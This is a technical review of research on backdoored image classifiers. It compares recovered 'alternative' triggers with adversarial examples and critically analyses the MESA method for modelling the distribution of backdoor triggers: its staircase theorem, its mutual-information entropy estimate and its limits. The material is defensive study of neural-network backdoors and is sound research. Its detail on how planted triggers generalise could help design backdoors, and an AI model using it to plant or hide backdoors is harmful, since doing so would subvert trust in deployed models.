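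The results at smaller limits suggest that the planted backdoor has some influence, but its direction is unclear. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the plain targeted attack succeeded on 97% to 99% of images when the backdoor was a fixed patch, Blend or WaNet, but on only 22% when it was Input-Aware, with the same architecture and photographs. Either the first three backdoors made the target class easier to reach, or training with Input-Aware made it harder. The success rate on a clean network would help decide between these explanations. It would also help interpret a later finding in the same paper, that the guided search keeps working after defences have suppressed the original trigger.

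### Telling alternative triggers from adversarial examples

An alternative trigger differs from other adversarial examples in that it works because of the backdoor. No definition based on the image alone can capture this difference. Sun and colleagues point out that a triggered image already meets the usual definition of an adversarial example, because it is a clean image with a limited change that makes the network misclassify it. One can test whether a pattern relies on the backdoor by trying the same procedure on a clean network, or by looking inside the backdoored network to see whether the pattern takes the same route as the original trigger.

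In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) used untargeted attacks, which push an image away from its correct class without aiming for a particular wrong class. On clean CIFAR-10 networks, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other classes. On networks with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40% of the wrong answers were the target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. The backdoored networks' adversarial examples were also closer to triggered images in feature space than a clean network's adversarial examples were. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) similarly finds that a backdoored network's adversarial examples are closer in feature space to triggered images than to a clean network's adversarial examples.

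Mu and colleagues suspect that the backdoor makes an adversarial attack easier, because the attack can use neurons that already respond strongly to small changes and lead to the target class. They prove a version of this for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern added to the image. Training on the poisoned images shifts the classifier's weights towards the trigger, so a certain share of any adversarial change must point in the trigger's direction. The proof does not extend to deep networks.

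Abad and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. In their backdoored networks, the target was among the classes that untargeted attacks reached least often, and with WaNet, only 1.03% of images ended up there. They explain that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest class boundary, which for most images does not lead into the backdoor region. Their WaNet backdoor was fairly weak, with an ASR of 60%, which might explain part of the disagreement. But they also saw no preference for the target with the fixed patch, which had an ASR of 97%. Neither paper's explanation accounts for the other's results.

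Karayalçin and colleagues found that the preference for the target class in their vision transformers depended on the dataset. Their CIFAR-10 results were closer to the 2024 paper's. On CIFAR-100, untargeted attacks sent only 0.2% of images to the target class in networks with the Blend backdoor and at most 4.1% in those with WaNet. They conclude that the effect occurs mainly on datasets with few classes, but this does not explain the conflicting CIFAR-10 results.

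Karayalçin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of change layer by layer, so as not to rely on the final features alone. With WaNet and with BPP, whose trigger slightly reduces the number of colours, adversarial examples that reached the target class already moved along the backdoor direction in the middle layers. With a fixed patch, the examples did so only in the last layers and less strongly, which the researchers attributed mostly to the network already predicting the target class by then. The difference makes sense, since a faint change to the whole image can imitate a warp or a loss of colours but not a bright square.

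This casts some doubt on the fixed-patch rows in the table above, because Abad and colleagues measured alignment only just before the final layer, but it does not refute those rows. Abad and colleagues' search was targeted, had a larger limit, and explicitly rewarded movement along *d*, whereas Karayalçin and colleagues used an untargeted attack with a limit of 8/255 on a different type of network.

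Triggers can also be compared by which neurons matter most to them. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) reports that in four backdoored models, the recovered and original triggers shared more than half of their ten most critical neurons. This overlap has the same weakness as alignment if the neurons are in a late layer, where some may simply signal the target class. It is more convincing when ordinary images of that class do not activate the same neurons.

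The best evidence so far for alternative triggers comes from fixed patches. The patches from Qiao and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues work on many images, and similar patches fail for classes or networks without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues write that the strongest evidence for a stable backdoor region would be a single alternative trigger that works across different images and models. They leave the search for one to future work, though the earlier patches already work across different images.

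It is still hard to predict how far a network will generalise from the trigger it was trained on. *Lilith* (2026) studies triggers that were absent from training and calls it unclear which properties of the internal representation allow them to work. The range of working triggers may also be narrow, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found for a backdoor in a language model.

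## Defining the distribution and dividing it into level sets

A network with one planted trigger can respond to many others. Qiao and colleagues wanted a model that could produce all of them, with stronger triggers appearing more often than weaker ones. They had no examples to train it on, because a defender starts with no working triggers and even the attacker knows only the planted one. But a defender can measure the ASR of any patch *x*, written *F*(*x*). (FeatureRE's image-altering network, also written *F*, is unrelated.) *F* also averages over positions, because the search stamps each candidate at random positions. This matters because a real defender would not know where the attacker places the patch.

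The usual generative models learn from examples. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a second network, which learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each real image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Here the examples would be working triggers, which the defender does not have. Qiao and colleagues therefore developed the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), which learns from *F* instead. It trains several generators, each to produce patches above a certain ASR, and mixes their outputs.

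### Is random sampling impractical?

A defender could instead collect working triggers first and then train an ordinary generative model on them. Testing every patch is impossible, because 27 numbers with 256 possible values each give about 10<sup>65</sup> patches. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples patches by taking a random walk through them. In its simplest form, each step changes the current patch slightly and computes the new ASR. The walk accepts the change if the ASR rises, and if the ASR falls, it accepts the change with a probability that is lower for larger falls. With the right probabilities and enough steps, the walk visits each region of trigger space in proportion to its probability under the desired distribution. Qiao and colleagues dismiss MCMC as impractical because trigger space has too many dimensions, but they report no experiment with it.

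Twenty-seven dimensions are few for this kind of method, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) had already used on whole images in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They wanted to estimate the share of small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it, even when that share is too small to measure by trying changes at random. They drew a set of random changes, kept the tenth that came closest to causing an error, and copied these to refill the set. They then moved each copy by a random walk that could not fall below the threshold they had just reached. They repeated this with higher thresholds until they reached changes that caused errors, then multiplied the shares kept at each threshold to get the overall share. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, an estimate took a few minutes. It closely matched the result of five billion random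 trials wherever errors were common enough for such trials to work.

How much of the output range a walk covers depends on how it chooses its steps. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled the space of all 28×28 grey images to find out how often a small digit classifier gives each output value. When they changed single pixels at random, the walk covered only outputs from −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days. It covered outputs from −55 to 18 within two rounds when they used the network's gradients to choose the changes. Their walk on a ResNet-18, the architecture that Qiao and colleagues attacked, had not converged.

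A walk can also reach an output value and still give a wrong estimate of how many images produce it. Liu and colleagues report that images with an output of 18 are e<sup>5500</sup> times rarer than images with the most common output. This cannot be right, since only about e<sup>4347</sup> images of that size exist. There are only about e<sup>150</sup> possible 3×3 colour patches, so a walk through them has far fewer points to cover.

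The computation needed for each step is a better argument against MCMC than the number of dimensions. Webb and colleagues ran the network once per step, but estimating the ASR of a patch takes one run for each test image. Their largest experiment moved 300 candidates by up to 2,000 steps each, or up to 600,000 steps in total, at each threshold. With 100 test images per patch, this would take up to 60 million runs per threshold. Qiao and colleagues trained each generator for 50 passes through the search images, or about 400,000 runs if each pass covers all 8,000 images. The real difference is probably smaller, because a patch has far fewer numbers than an image, and Webb and colleagues needed fewer steps for smaller images.

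A random walk can also get stuck in one group of working patches if only failing patches lie between it and the next group. Zhang, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports*, acknowledge that MCMC can be fragile when a distribution has many dimensions or several separate peaks. A common remedy is parallel tempering, which runs several walks at once, some on flattened versions of the distribution where crossing between peaks is easier. The walks occasionally swap positions, so the walk on the original distribution can reach other peaks.

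Learned generators can miss peaks too. *No Trick, No Treat* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared parallel tempering with neural networks that learn to sample from a density without examples. The test distribution was a mixture of 40 Gaussians. Almost all the networks needed several orders of magnitude more evaluations of the density than running parallel tempering and then fitting a generative model to its samples. Most of them also lost peaks without the part of the method that follows the density's gradient, even though they had covered every peak before training. *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (2025) likewise reports that learning without examples is much less efficient than fitting a model to samples from parallel tempering.

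These networks build up their samples in many small steps, whereas MESA's generators produce a patch in one pass, so the figures do not apply directly to MESA. Still, the claim that MCMC is impractical for nine-pixel patches needs experimental support. A defender who used MCMC might need more computation per network but would have a sampler with a known theoretical guarantee.

### Linking the attack success rate to a density

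To speak of a distribution of triggers, one has to decide how probable each patch should be. Qiao and colleagues describe this with a density *f*, where *f*(*x*) is the probability per unit of volume around the patch *x*. Volume here means the 27-dimensional equivalent of area. They assume that the density determines the ASR through a function *g*:

$$
F(x)=g(f(x))
$$

The function *g* is strictly increasing, so a patch with a higher ASR has a higher density, and two patches with the same ASR have the same density. In the simplest case, the density is proportional to the ASR, so a patch that works 90% of the time is twice as probable as one that works 45% of the time. If the density is instead proportional to the square of the ASR, which the assumption also allows, the first patch is four times as probable.

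Qiao and colleagues also require the slope of *g*, *g*′, to be at least some positive number *ω*. This rules out stretches where the density changes considerably but the ASR hardly changes. There, a small error in the ASR would cause a large error in the density. Another NeurIPS reviewer did not understand what *g*′ was or why one could compare it with a number.

MESA then divides trigger space by ASR. For a chosen number of levels *N*, it uses the thresholds *β*<sub>i</sub> = *i*/*N* and defines the level sets

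$$
X_i=\{x: F(x)>\beta_i\},\qquad i=1,\dots,N
$$

With *N* = 4, *X*<sub>1</sub> contains every patch with an ASR above 25%, *X*<sub>2</sub> every patch above 50%, and *X*<sub>3</sub> every patch above 75%. *X*<sub>4</sub> is always empty because no ASR exceeds 100%. The sets are nested, since a patch that works more than 75% of the time also works more than 50% of the time. Because *g* is increasing, each set consists of the patches whose density *f* is above a certain value. The reviewer who had asked about positions wrote that they understood the reason for using several generators only after realising that each one learns a level set.

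### The staircase theorem

Each generator *G*<sub>i</sub> should cover its level set evenly. Qiao and colleagues achieve this in theory by maximising the entropy of the generator's output while keeping the output inside the set. On a set with volume *V*<sub>i</sub>, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy, log *V*<sub>i</sub>, so a perfect generator has the density *p*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) = 1/*V*<sub>i</sub> inside the set and zero outside.

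The theorem shows how to rebuild *F* from these uniform distributions. Multiplying *p*<sub>i</sub> by the volume *V*<sub>i</sub> gives a function that equals 1 inside *X*<sub>i</sub> and 0 outside. Adding up these functions counts how many level sets contain a patch, and dividing by *N* gives the approximation

$$
\hat F(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\,p_i(x),\qquad
\big|\hat F(x)-F(x)\big|\le\frac{1}{N}
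$$

The term for an empty set is zero. With *N* = 10, a patch with an ASR of 62% exceeds the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, so it belongs to six level sets and the approximation gives 6/10 = 0.6. In general, the approximation rounds the ASR down to a multiple of 1/*N*, so it is never off by more than 1/*N* and approaches *F* as *N* grows.

The bound is the same for a patch with 27 numbers as for one with 27,000, but only because the theorem assumes perfect generators. Training generators to cover a complicated set evenly may become much harder as the number of dimensions grows, and the bound does not account for this difficulty.

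To sample from the mixture, MESA picks a generator at random, with probability *γ*<sub>i</sub> for generator *G*<sub>i</sub>, and then draws a patch from it. The following mixing weights make the result approximate *f*:

$$
\gamma_i\propto\frac{V_i}{g'\big(g^{-1}(\beta_i)\big)}
$$

The numerator includes the volume because a generator with a larger set spreads its patches more thinly. The denominator converts steps in ASR into steps in density. Where *g* is steep, the ASR rises by 1/*N* for a small rise in density, so the corresponding level should add little. If *g* is a straight line, its slope is the same at every level and cancels, leaving weights proportional to volume.

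Qiao and colleagues prove that the mixture approaches *f* as *N* grows, but they don't say how fast. The rate is probably about 1/(*Nω*), because with a minimum slope of *ω*, an ASR step of 1/*N* corresponds to a density step of at most that size. A smaller *ω* therefore generally requires more levels.

A defender also has to find the volumes. Qiao and colleagues compute them by raising *e* to the power of each generator's entropy, so overestimating the entropy by 1 makes the weight 2.7 times too large. The method of Webb and colleagues would provide the relative volumes directly. For example, if half of the patches sampled uniformly from *X*<sub>1</sub> also exceed the next threshold, *X*<sub>2</sub> has half the volume of *X*<sub>1</sub>.

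### A worked example with four levels

Suppose *N* = 4 and the level sets have volumes of 8, 4, 2 and 0 in some unit. They divide the working patches into three regions. The outer region contains the patches in *X*<sub>1</sub> but not *X*<sub>2</sub> and has a volume of 8 − 4 = 4. The middle region contains those in *X*<sub>2</sub> but not *X*<sub>3</sub> and has a volume of 4 − 2 = 2. The inner region is *X*<sub>3</sub>, which also has a volume of 2.

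MESA picks each of the three generators with probability proportional to the volume of its set, which gives 8/14, 4/14 and 2/14. Each generator then adds the same density, 1/14, everywhere in its set. An outer patch belongs to one set, a middle patch to two and an inner patch to three, so their densities are 1/14, 2/14 and 3/14.

With equal weights, MESA picks each of the three generators a third of the time. The first adds a density of 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24, the second adds 1/3 × 1/4 = 2/24, and the third adds 1/3 × 1/2 = 4/24. The total density is therefore 1/24 in the outer region, 3/24 in the middle and 7/24 in the inner region.

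| | Outer region | Middle region | Inner region |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% |
| Volume | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Staircase estimate of *F* | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Relative density, volume weights | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of sampled patches, volume weights | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Relative density, equal weights | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Share of sampled patches, equal weights | 17% | 25% | 58% |

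Volume weights give densities in the ratio 1:2:3, the same ratio as the estimated ASRs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Equal weights give the strongest patches a much higher relative density. The theorem would still recover an ASR of 0.25 for the outer patches, but finding that value from the equally weighted mixture would require knowing the volumes.

In 27 dimensions the difference can be much larger. Shrinking every side of a 27-dimensional box by 23% reduces its volume more than a thousandfold. If the volume fell by a factor of 1,000 from each level set to the next, volume weights would draw more than 99% of the patches from the outer region, where triggers work less than half the time. Equal weights would draw at least a third of the patches from the inner region. A defender who wants strong triggers for retraining would probably prefer equal weights, even though the mixture no longer follows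 the ASR.

### What the practical method estimates

Qiao and colleagues do not try to recover *f* in their experiments. They write that *g* "can be arbitrarily decided" and leave it undefined, on the grounds that a defence does not need an accurate *f*. They choose thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 by hand and use either a single generator or a roughly equal mixture of all three. For the mixture, they draw ten triggers for retraining, four from the generator for 0.9 and three from each of the other two.

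The 1/*N* bound does not cover these thresholds because they are unevenly spaced. One could still build a staircase from them by using the gaps between thresholds as step heights, which would make the weights proportional to 0.5*V*<sub>1</sub>, 0.3*V*<sub>2</sub> and 0.1*V*<sub>3</sub>. But a patch with an ASR of 49% would lie outside all three sets and get an estimated ASR of zero, so the error could be almost 0.5.

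According to the weight formula, equal weights are correct for an increasing *g* whose slope at each threshold is proportional to the volume of the level set there. In the example, *g* would have to be four times as steep at the first threshold as at the third. Since the volumes depend on the network, this *g* would differ between backdoored networks. The equal mixture therefore favours stronger triggers, but it does not estimate a density specified in advance.

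The reviewer who had asked about positions called the assumption *F* = *g*(*f*) "somewhat idealistic" but thought it held reasonably well for backdoor triggers. The assumption seems hard to test by experiment. Nobody can observe *f* separately from *F*, so a defender can pick a suitable *g* and calculate the density from the ASR. The assumption would be an empirical claim if *f* meant, for example, the probability that an attacker had used each patch. It would then probably be false, because many recovered patches have a higher ASR than the patch the attacker actually used and would therefore count as more probable.

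Any increasing function *g* is allowed, but the choice matters a great deal. Suppose that one patch in a million works every time and that the rest have an ASR of 1%, just because the network makes occasional mistakes. If the density is proportional to the ASR, only about 0.01% of the probability falls on the working patches, because the others are so numerous. A generator that reproduced this distribution perfectly would be almost worthless to a defender.

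The same example shows that the error bound is limited, because a small error in the ASR of every patch can add up to a very large error in the distribution. With *N* = 10, the staircase gives the useless patches an ASR of 0 instead of 0.01, which is well within the allowed error of 0.1. But it then puts all the probability on the working patches, which should get only 0.01% of it.

The result also depends on the trigger space. A defender who considers only black-and-white 3×3 patches has 512 candidates and can measure the ASR of each one. A defender who allows every colour needs a generator, and one who also allows larger or partly transparent patches must search a different space with different volumes. The scale for colour also matters. Half of all pixel values lie below 128, but a typical screen emits only about 22% of its maximum light at that value. A generator that covers pixel values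 evenly will therefore produce dark pixels more often than one that covers light levels evenly.

The phrase "the full distribution of triggers" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses *g* and a trigger space. Once the defender has fixed the trigger space, the rule for stamping patches and the test images, the level sets, such as the set of patches with an ASR above 90%, are the same for any *g*. MESA trains its individual generators to cover these sets, and a defender can check any patch they produce by measuring its ASR.

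The reviewer who had asked about positions also worried about the size of the support, the set of patches with nonzero probability. The reviewer thought the support had to be small, because the experiments covered only 51 patterns, and that computation might grow in proportion to its size. However, those 51 patterns were the triggers planted in the test networks. For each network, the generator searched all 3×3 colour patches without testing them one by one. If computation had grown in proportion to the number of possible patches, even these experiments would have been impossible.

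A larger or more irregular level set may need a bigger generator and longer training to cover evenly, and the staircase theorem gives no estimate of how much bigger or longer. For CIFAR-100, Qiao and colleagues widened the generator's hidden layers from 512 to 2,048 units, although each patch still had only 27 numbers. They did not test larger patches.

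## Training generators without sample triggers

To train the generator for one level set, MESA uses it to make patches, measures how well they work on the backdoored network, and estimates how varied they are with a second small network. It then adjusts the generator so that its patches pass the threshold and vary as much as possible.

### One training step

Suppose a defender suspects class *c* and wants patches above the threshold *β* = 0.8. One training step goes as follows:

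1. Draw a batch of noise vectors *z*, each with 64 random numbers.
2. Run them through the generator *G*, which turns each vector into 27 numbers, the colours of a 3×3 patch.
3. Draw a batch of clean images and stamp the patches on them at random positions.
4. Run the stamped images through the backdoored network and read the probability it gives to class *c*.
5. Estimate the entropy of the patches with a second network *T*, called the statistics network.
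6. Adjust the weights of *T* to improve the entropy estimate and the weights of *G* to lower the loss. The weights of the backdoored network stay fixed.

The generator's loss is

$$
L=\max\big(0,\;\beta-F(G(z))\big)-\alpha\,\hat I_T
$$

Here *F*(*G*(*z*)) is the probability from step 4, *Î*<sub>T</sub> is the entropy estimate from step 5, and *α* sets how much variety counts.

The first term is a hinge, which penalises a patch only if its score is below the threshold. With *β* = 0.8, a patch that scores 0.62 has a penalty of 0.18, while patches that score 0.81 and 0.99 have none. The penalty is flat above the threshold because a level set includes all such patches equally. If it kept falling, the generator would drift towards the strongest patches. The second term lowers the loss when the patches are more varied.

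The ASR cannot serve as *F* during training because it changes only when an image switches class. A tiny change in colour usually has no effect on it, so the generator has no gradient to learn from. Qiao and colleagues instead use the network's probability for class *c*, which changes smoothly. The two measures can disagree. A patch that gives the target class a probability of 60% on every image has an ASR of 100% but fails a threshold of 0.8. Conversely, an average probability of 0.8 guarantees an ASR of only about 60%, because the probability could be 100% on three images in five and 50% on the other two. Backdoored networks tend to be confident about triggered images, so the difference is probably small in practice.

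The published loss also doesn't specify whether the hinge applies to each stamped image or to a patch's average over many images. Suppose a patch works perfectly on 85% of images and never on the rest. If the hinge applies to the average, which is 0.85, the patch has no penalty. If it applies to each image separately, each failure has a penalty of 0.8, and the patch's average penalty is 0.12.

Both networks are small. The generator has three fully connected layers with 512 hidden units. The statistics network converts the patch and the noise into 512 numbers each, adds them, and reduces the result to a single number in two more layers. Qiao and colleagues trained both with Adam, a standard optimiser. The generator has more noise inputs than its 27 outputs. With fewer than 27 inputs, it could not fill a level set, because it could only reach a surface with no volume in trigger space.

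### Estimating entropy with a second network

The entropy of the patches *X* is the average of −log *p*(*x*), where *p* is their density. The generator produces patches but does not give their density, so the defender cannot compute the entropy directly. Qiao and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For the patch *X* and its noise *Z*, it is

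$$
I(X;Z)=h(X)-h(X\mid Z)
$$

where *h*(*X*) is the entropy of the patches and *h*(*X* | *Z*) is the entropy that remains once the noise is known. They argue that the noise determines the patch completely, so *h*(*X* | *Z*) = 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy.

To estimate the mutual information, they use a method known as MINE. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train a network *T* to score pairs of values. In MESA, a matched pair is a patch with the noise that produced it, and a mismatched pair is a patch with unrelated noise. For any scoring network,

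$$
I(X;Z)\;\ge\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{matched}}T\;-\;\log\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{mismatched}}e^{T}\Big)
$$

Training *T* to raise the right-hand side brings this lower bound closer to the true value. If every patch is the same, the patches carry no information about the noise, and the bound cannot exceed zero. If the patches vary with the noise, *T* can learn to score matched pairs higher than mismatched ones. The generator can also raise the bound by making its patches easier to match to their noise. Both networks are therefore trained to increase this part of the loss's bound, whereas the two networks in a GAN are trained against each other.

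In their loss, Qiao and colleagues write the mutual information estimate with only the unrelated noise. Calculating it also requires pairing patches with the noise that produced them, because a patch has no mutual information with unrelated noise.

Belghazi and colleagues tested their estimator, MINE, on pairs of Gaussian variables whose mutual information they could calculate. With one dimension each, the estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true values, and with twenty dimensions they were clearly better than those from a nearest-neighbour method. They also used MINE to make GANs produce more varied images. On a dataset of three stacked handwritten digits, which has 1,000 possible combinations, a standard GAN produced 99 of them. A GAN with MINE produced all 1,000, as did a rival method called PacGAN.

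Unlike MESA, their GAN maximised the mutual information between the image and only part of the noise, which they call the code. Once the code was known, the image still varied with the rest of the noise. MESA uses all of the noise, so its output has no randomness left once the noise is known.

### How *α* and *β* change the patches

Qiao and colleagues trained generators with different settings on one backdoored network and plotted the patches. With *β* = 0.8 and *α* = 0, the generator's output collapsed to a small number of points. The loss doesn't prevent this, because a generator that returns the same working patch for every noise vector already has a loss of zero. With *α* = 10, the patches spread out much further, but their average ASR was low. With *α* = 0.1, the generator avoided both problems, and they used this value in their main experiments. They write that any fixed value between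 0.1 and 1 is "empirically okay".

One can calculate what the loss would produce with a perfect entropy estimate and a perfectly flexible generator. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, study models that assign each input an energy and make inputs with low energy more probable. A generator that minimises its average energy minus its entropy has an ideal density proportional to e<sup>−energy</sup>. MESA's loss has this form if the energy is the hinge penalty divided by *α*, so the ideal density is

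$$
p(x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\max(0,\;\beta-F(x))}{\alpha}\Big)
$$

All patches above the threshold are equally probable, as the staircase theorem requires. Patches below it are less probable but still possible. The table gives their density relative to that of a patch above the threshold, for *β* = 0.8.

| *α* | Patch with *F* = 0.5 | Patch with *F* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.0003 |
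| 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

At *α* = 10, the ideal generator would give working patches barely more probability than useless ones, which fits the low ASR in the experiment. The results at smaller values of *α* fit less well. At *α* = 0.1, a working patch is about 3,000 times as probable as a useless one, but there may be far more than 3,000 useless patches for each working one. If one patch in a million worked, more than 99% of the ideal generator's output would fail. An ideal generator could match the trained generators' average ASR of more than 94.3% only if roughly one in 180 possible patches worked at least some of the time.

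A defender could check this by stamping a few thousand random patches on test images, but Qiao and colleagues do not report doing so. It seems more likely that the trained generators spread out less than the ideal one. At *α* = 1, a useless patch should be almost half as probable as a working one, so the ideal generator would produce mostly useless patches unless working ones were common throughout trigger space. The low ASR that Qiao and colleagues report at *α* = 10 suggests that they are not. If *α* = 1 is still usable, the entropy estimate probably rewards variety much less than the true entropy would.

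Geng and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a toy problem. They fixed the energy so that the ideal output was a known distribution, then trained only the generator. The generator collapsed onto part of that distribution, and the distance between its output and the target never came close to zero.

In the other set of runs, Qiao and colleagues kept *α* at 0.1 and used thresholds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The patches covered a wider range as the threshold fell, and the range for each threshold mostly contained the range for the next higher one. Nested level sets should look like this, but the plots are weak evidence of nesting because they reduce each patch from 27 numbers to two by principal component analysis. This method keeps the directions in which the patches vary most, so patches that differ greatly can still end up in the same place. Qiao and colleagues also left out patches that were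 very close to others, so the plots cannot show whether a generator covers its set evenly.

### When mutual information is infinite

Setting *h*(*X* | *Z*) to zero is correct for quantities with a finite number of possible values, but not for continuous ones. A number spread evenly over an interval of width *w* has entropy log *w*, which falls without limit as the interval shrinks. The noise determines the patch exactly, so the patch's remaining entropy once the noise is known is −∞, and the mutual information is infinite.

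*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the mutual information between a continuous input and a continuous output is infinite for any deep network. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reports that this also holds for many common networks whose output is not fully continuous, including those with leaky ReLU units, which MESA's generator uses. Like MESA, *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (2019) mistakenly sets the remaining entropy of a deterministic generator to zero, and Geng and colleagues point out that it is −∞. None of the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews of MESA raised the issue.

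The error matters because mutual information does not change when the generator's output shrinks. Suppose one generator covers a level set evenly, and a second produces the same patches but with each moved 99.9% of the way towards a single working patch. The second generator's patches look practically identical to each other, and its entropy is lower by 27 × log 1,000, or about 187. But each patch still corresponds to the same noise, so the mutual information is unchanged. Maximising the true mutual information would therefore not prevent the collapse that the entropy term is meant to prevent.

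In practice the term does spread the patches out, as the runs with different *α* show. This is probably because *T* is a small network whose scores change gradually with colour. It can match patches to their noise only if the patches differ enough, so training pushes the generator to make them differ. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) argue in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that estimates of mutual information in deterministic networks generally reflect the geometry of the outputs and the properties of the estimator. For MESA, this means that the amount of spread depends on the size and training of *T*, and the staircase theorem does not cover a measure with this dependence.

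A small amount of Gaussian noise on each patch would repair the identity. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the entropy that remains once *z* is known is

$$
h(X\mid Z)=\tfrac{27}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big)
$$

Geng and colleagues add noise to the generator's output so that the output's entropy given the input is the same for every generator. Maximising the mutual information between input and output then also maximises the output's entropy. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) had already treated a generator's output as a narrow Gaussian, so the constant conditional entropy could be dropped.

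Rounding the colours to the 256 values that an image file can store would also make the original identity correct, because the patches would then have finitely many possible values. However, rounding gives the generator no gradient to follow. *Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models* (2020) takes a more lenient view, in which the infinite term is ignored and only the output's entropy remains. Maximising that entropy is then equivalent to maximising the mutual information. This supports Qiao and colleagues' choice of objective, but it does not show that MINE measures that objective when the patches contain no added noise.

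Geng and colleagues also compute a generator's entropy without mutual information. They add the entropy of its input noise to the average logarithm of how much the generator stretches volumes. This requires at least as many outputs as noise inputs, so it does not apply to MESA's generator, which has 64 inputs and 27 outputs. A defender could reduce the noise to 27 numbers, but the generator would also have to be one-to-one, because the formula overstates the entropy if different noise vectors can produce the same patch.

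### How much information the estimator can measure

Even after this repair, the mutual information may be too large to estimate reliably. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method computes a lower bound from *N* samples and is correct with 99% confidence whatever the distribution, its bound will almost always be at most 2 log *N* + 5.

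This limit is severe for patches. If the colours run from 0 to 1, the generator covers all possible patches evenly, and the added noise has *σ* = 0.01, the mutual information is about 86. With one new patch for each stamped image, training produces about 400,000 patches. Even if all of them came from the final generator, they could guarantee a bound of only about 31. Guaranteeing 86 would take about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> patches.

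The problem comes from the average of e<sup>T</sup> over the mismatched pairs, which a few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate. For example, let *T* be 20 on one mismatched pair in a million and 0 on the rest. The true average of e<sup>T</sup> is about 486. A batch of 128 pairs will almost certainly miss the rare pair and give an average of 1, so the estimate of mutual information is too high by log 486, or about 6.2. The formula is a lower bound only for exact averages, so an estimate from a batch can exceed the true value.

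McAllester and Stratos found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. They show that the required number grows exponentially with the range of *T*'s possible scores. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) describes MINE as biased, with a variance that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

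The entropy term may still be useful. McAllester and Stratos accept that estimators without guarantees can work in practice, and MESA only needs an estimate good enough to identify which changes to the generator increase variety. An accurate value would matter for the volume weights in the staircase construction, but Qiao and colleagues do not use these weights.

Other estimators may suit this purpose better. *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* reports that an estimator based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence worked better in practice than one based on the usual definition of mutual information. The Jensen–Shannon estimator replaces the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for high scores, so rare pairs have less influence. *A Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Robust Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) relays a suggestion that such estimators may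 suit maximising mutual information better than measuring it precisely. Qiao and colleagues did not compare estimators, and no theorem guarantees that the one they used produces uniform coverage.

### Level sets made of separate clusters

Even with a perfect entropy estimate, a generator could not cover some level sets exactly. Its output varies continuously with its noise, so it cannot cover separate clusters without also producing patches between them. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that a continuous generator for such a set always has a positive probability of producing outputs outside it. Qiao and colleagues specify Gaussian noise in their algorithm and uniform noise in their experimental details, but the result holds for both.

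*Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) shows where outputs that fall between clusters come from. In a GAN trained on two clusters, the noise space split into two regions separated by a narrow strip where a small change in the noise caused a large change in the output. A steeper generator makes this strip narrower but cannot remove it.

The generator for the checkerboard trigger produced the original, its inverse and transitional patterns. The transitional patterns may appear only because the generator's output changes continuously between the two checkerboards. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the checkerboards are √27, or about 5.2, apart. Suppose the generator divides Gaussian noise down the middle, with one checkerboard on each side, and its output moves 50 units for each unit of noise. The strip of noise that produces transitional patterns is then about 0.1 wide and contains about 4%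 of the noise. A plot of 2,000 patches would include about 80 transitional ones, even if none of them worked. An average ASR of 94% or more is compatible with that many failures. The transitional patterns could also be real triggers.

A generator can avoid producing such patches by leaving out a cluster, a trade-off that *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes for GANs. In MESA's loss, covering two equally large clusters instead of one raises the entropy by log 2, or 0.69, which lowers the loss by 0.069 at *α* = 0.1. At *β* = 0.9, a patch that never works has a penalty of 0.9. If we ignore the small amount of entropy that the transitional patches add, a rough calculation shows that covering both clusters lowers the loss only if patches that never work make up less than about 7.7% of the output. If the second cluster has only 1% of the volume of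 the first, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The loss therefore favours dropping small, isolated clusters, even if one of them contains the attacker's original trigger.

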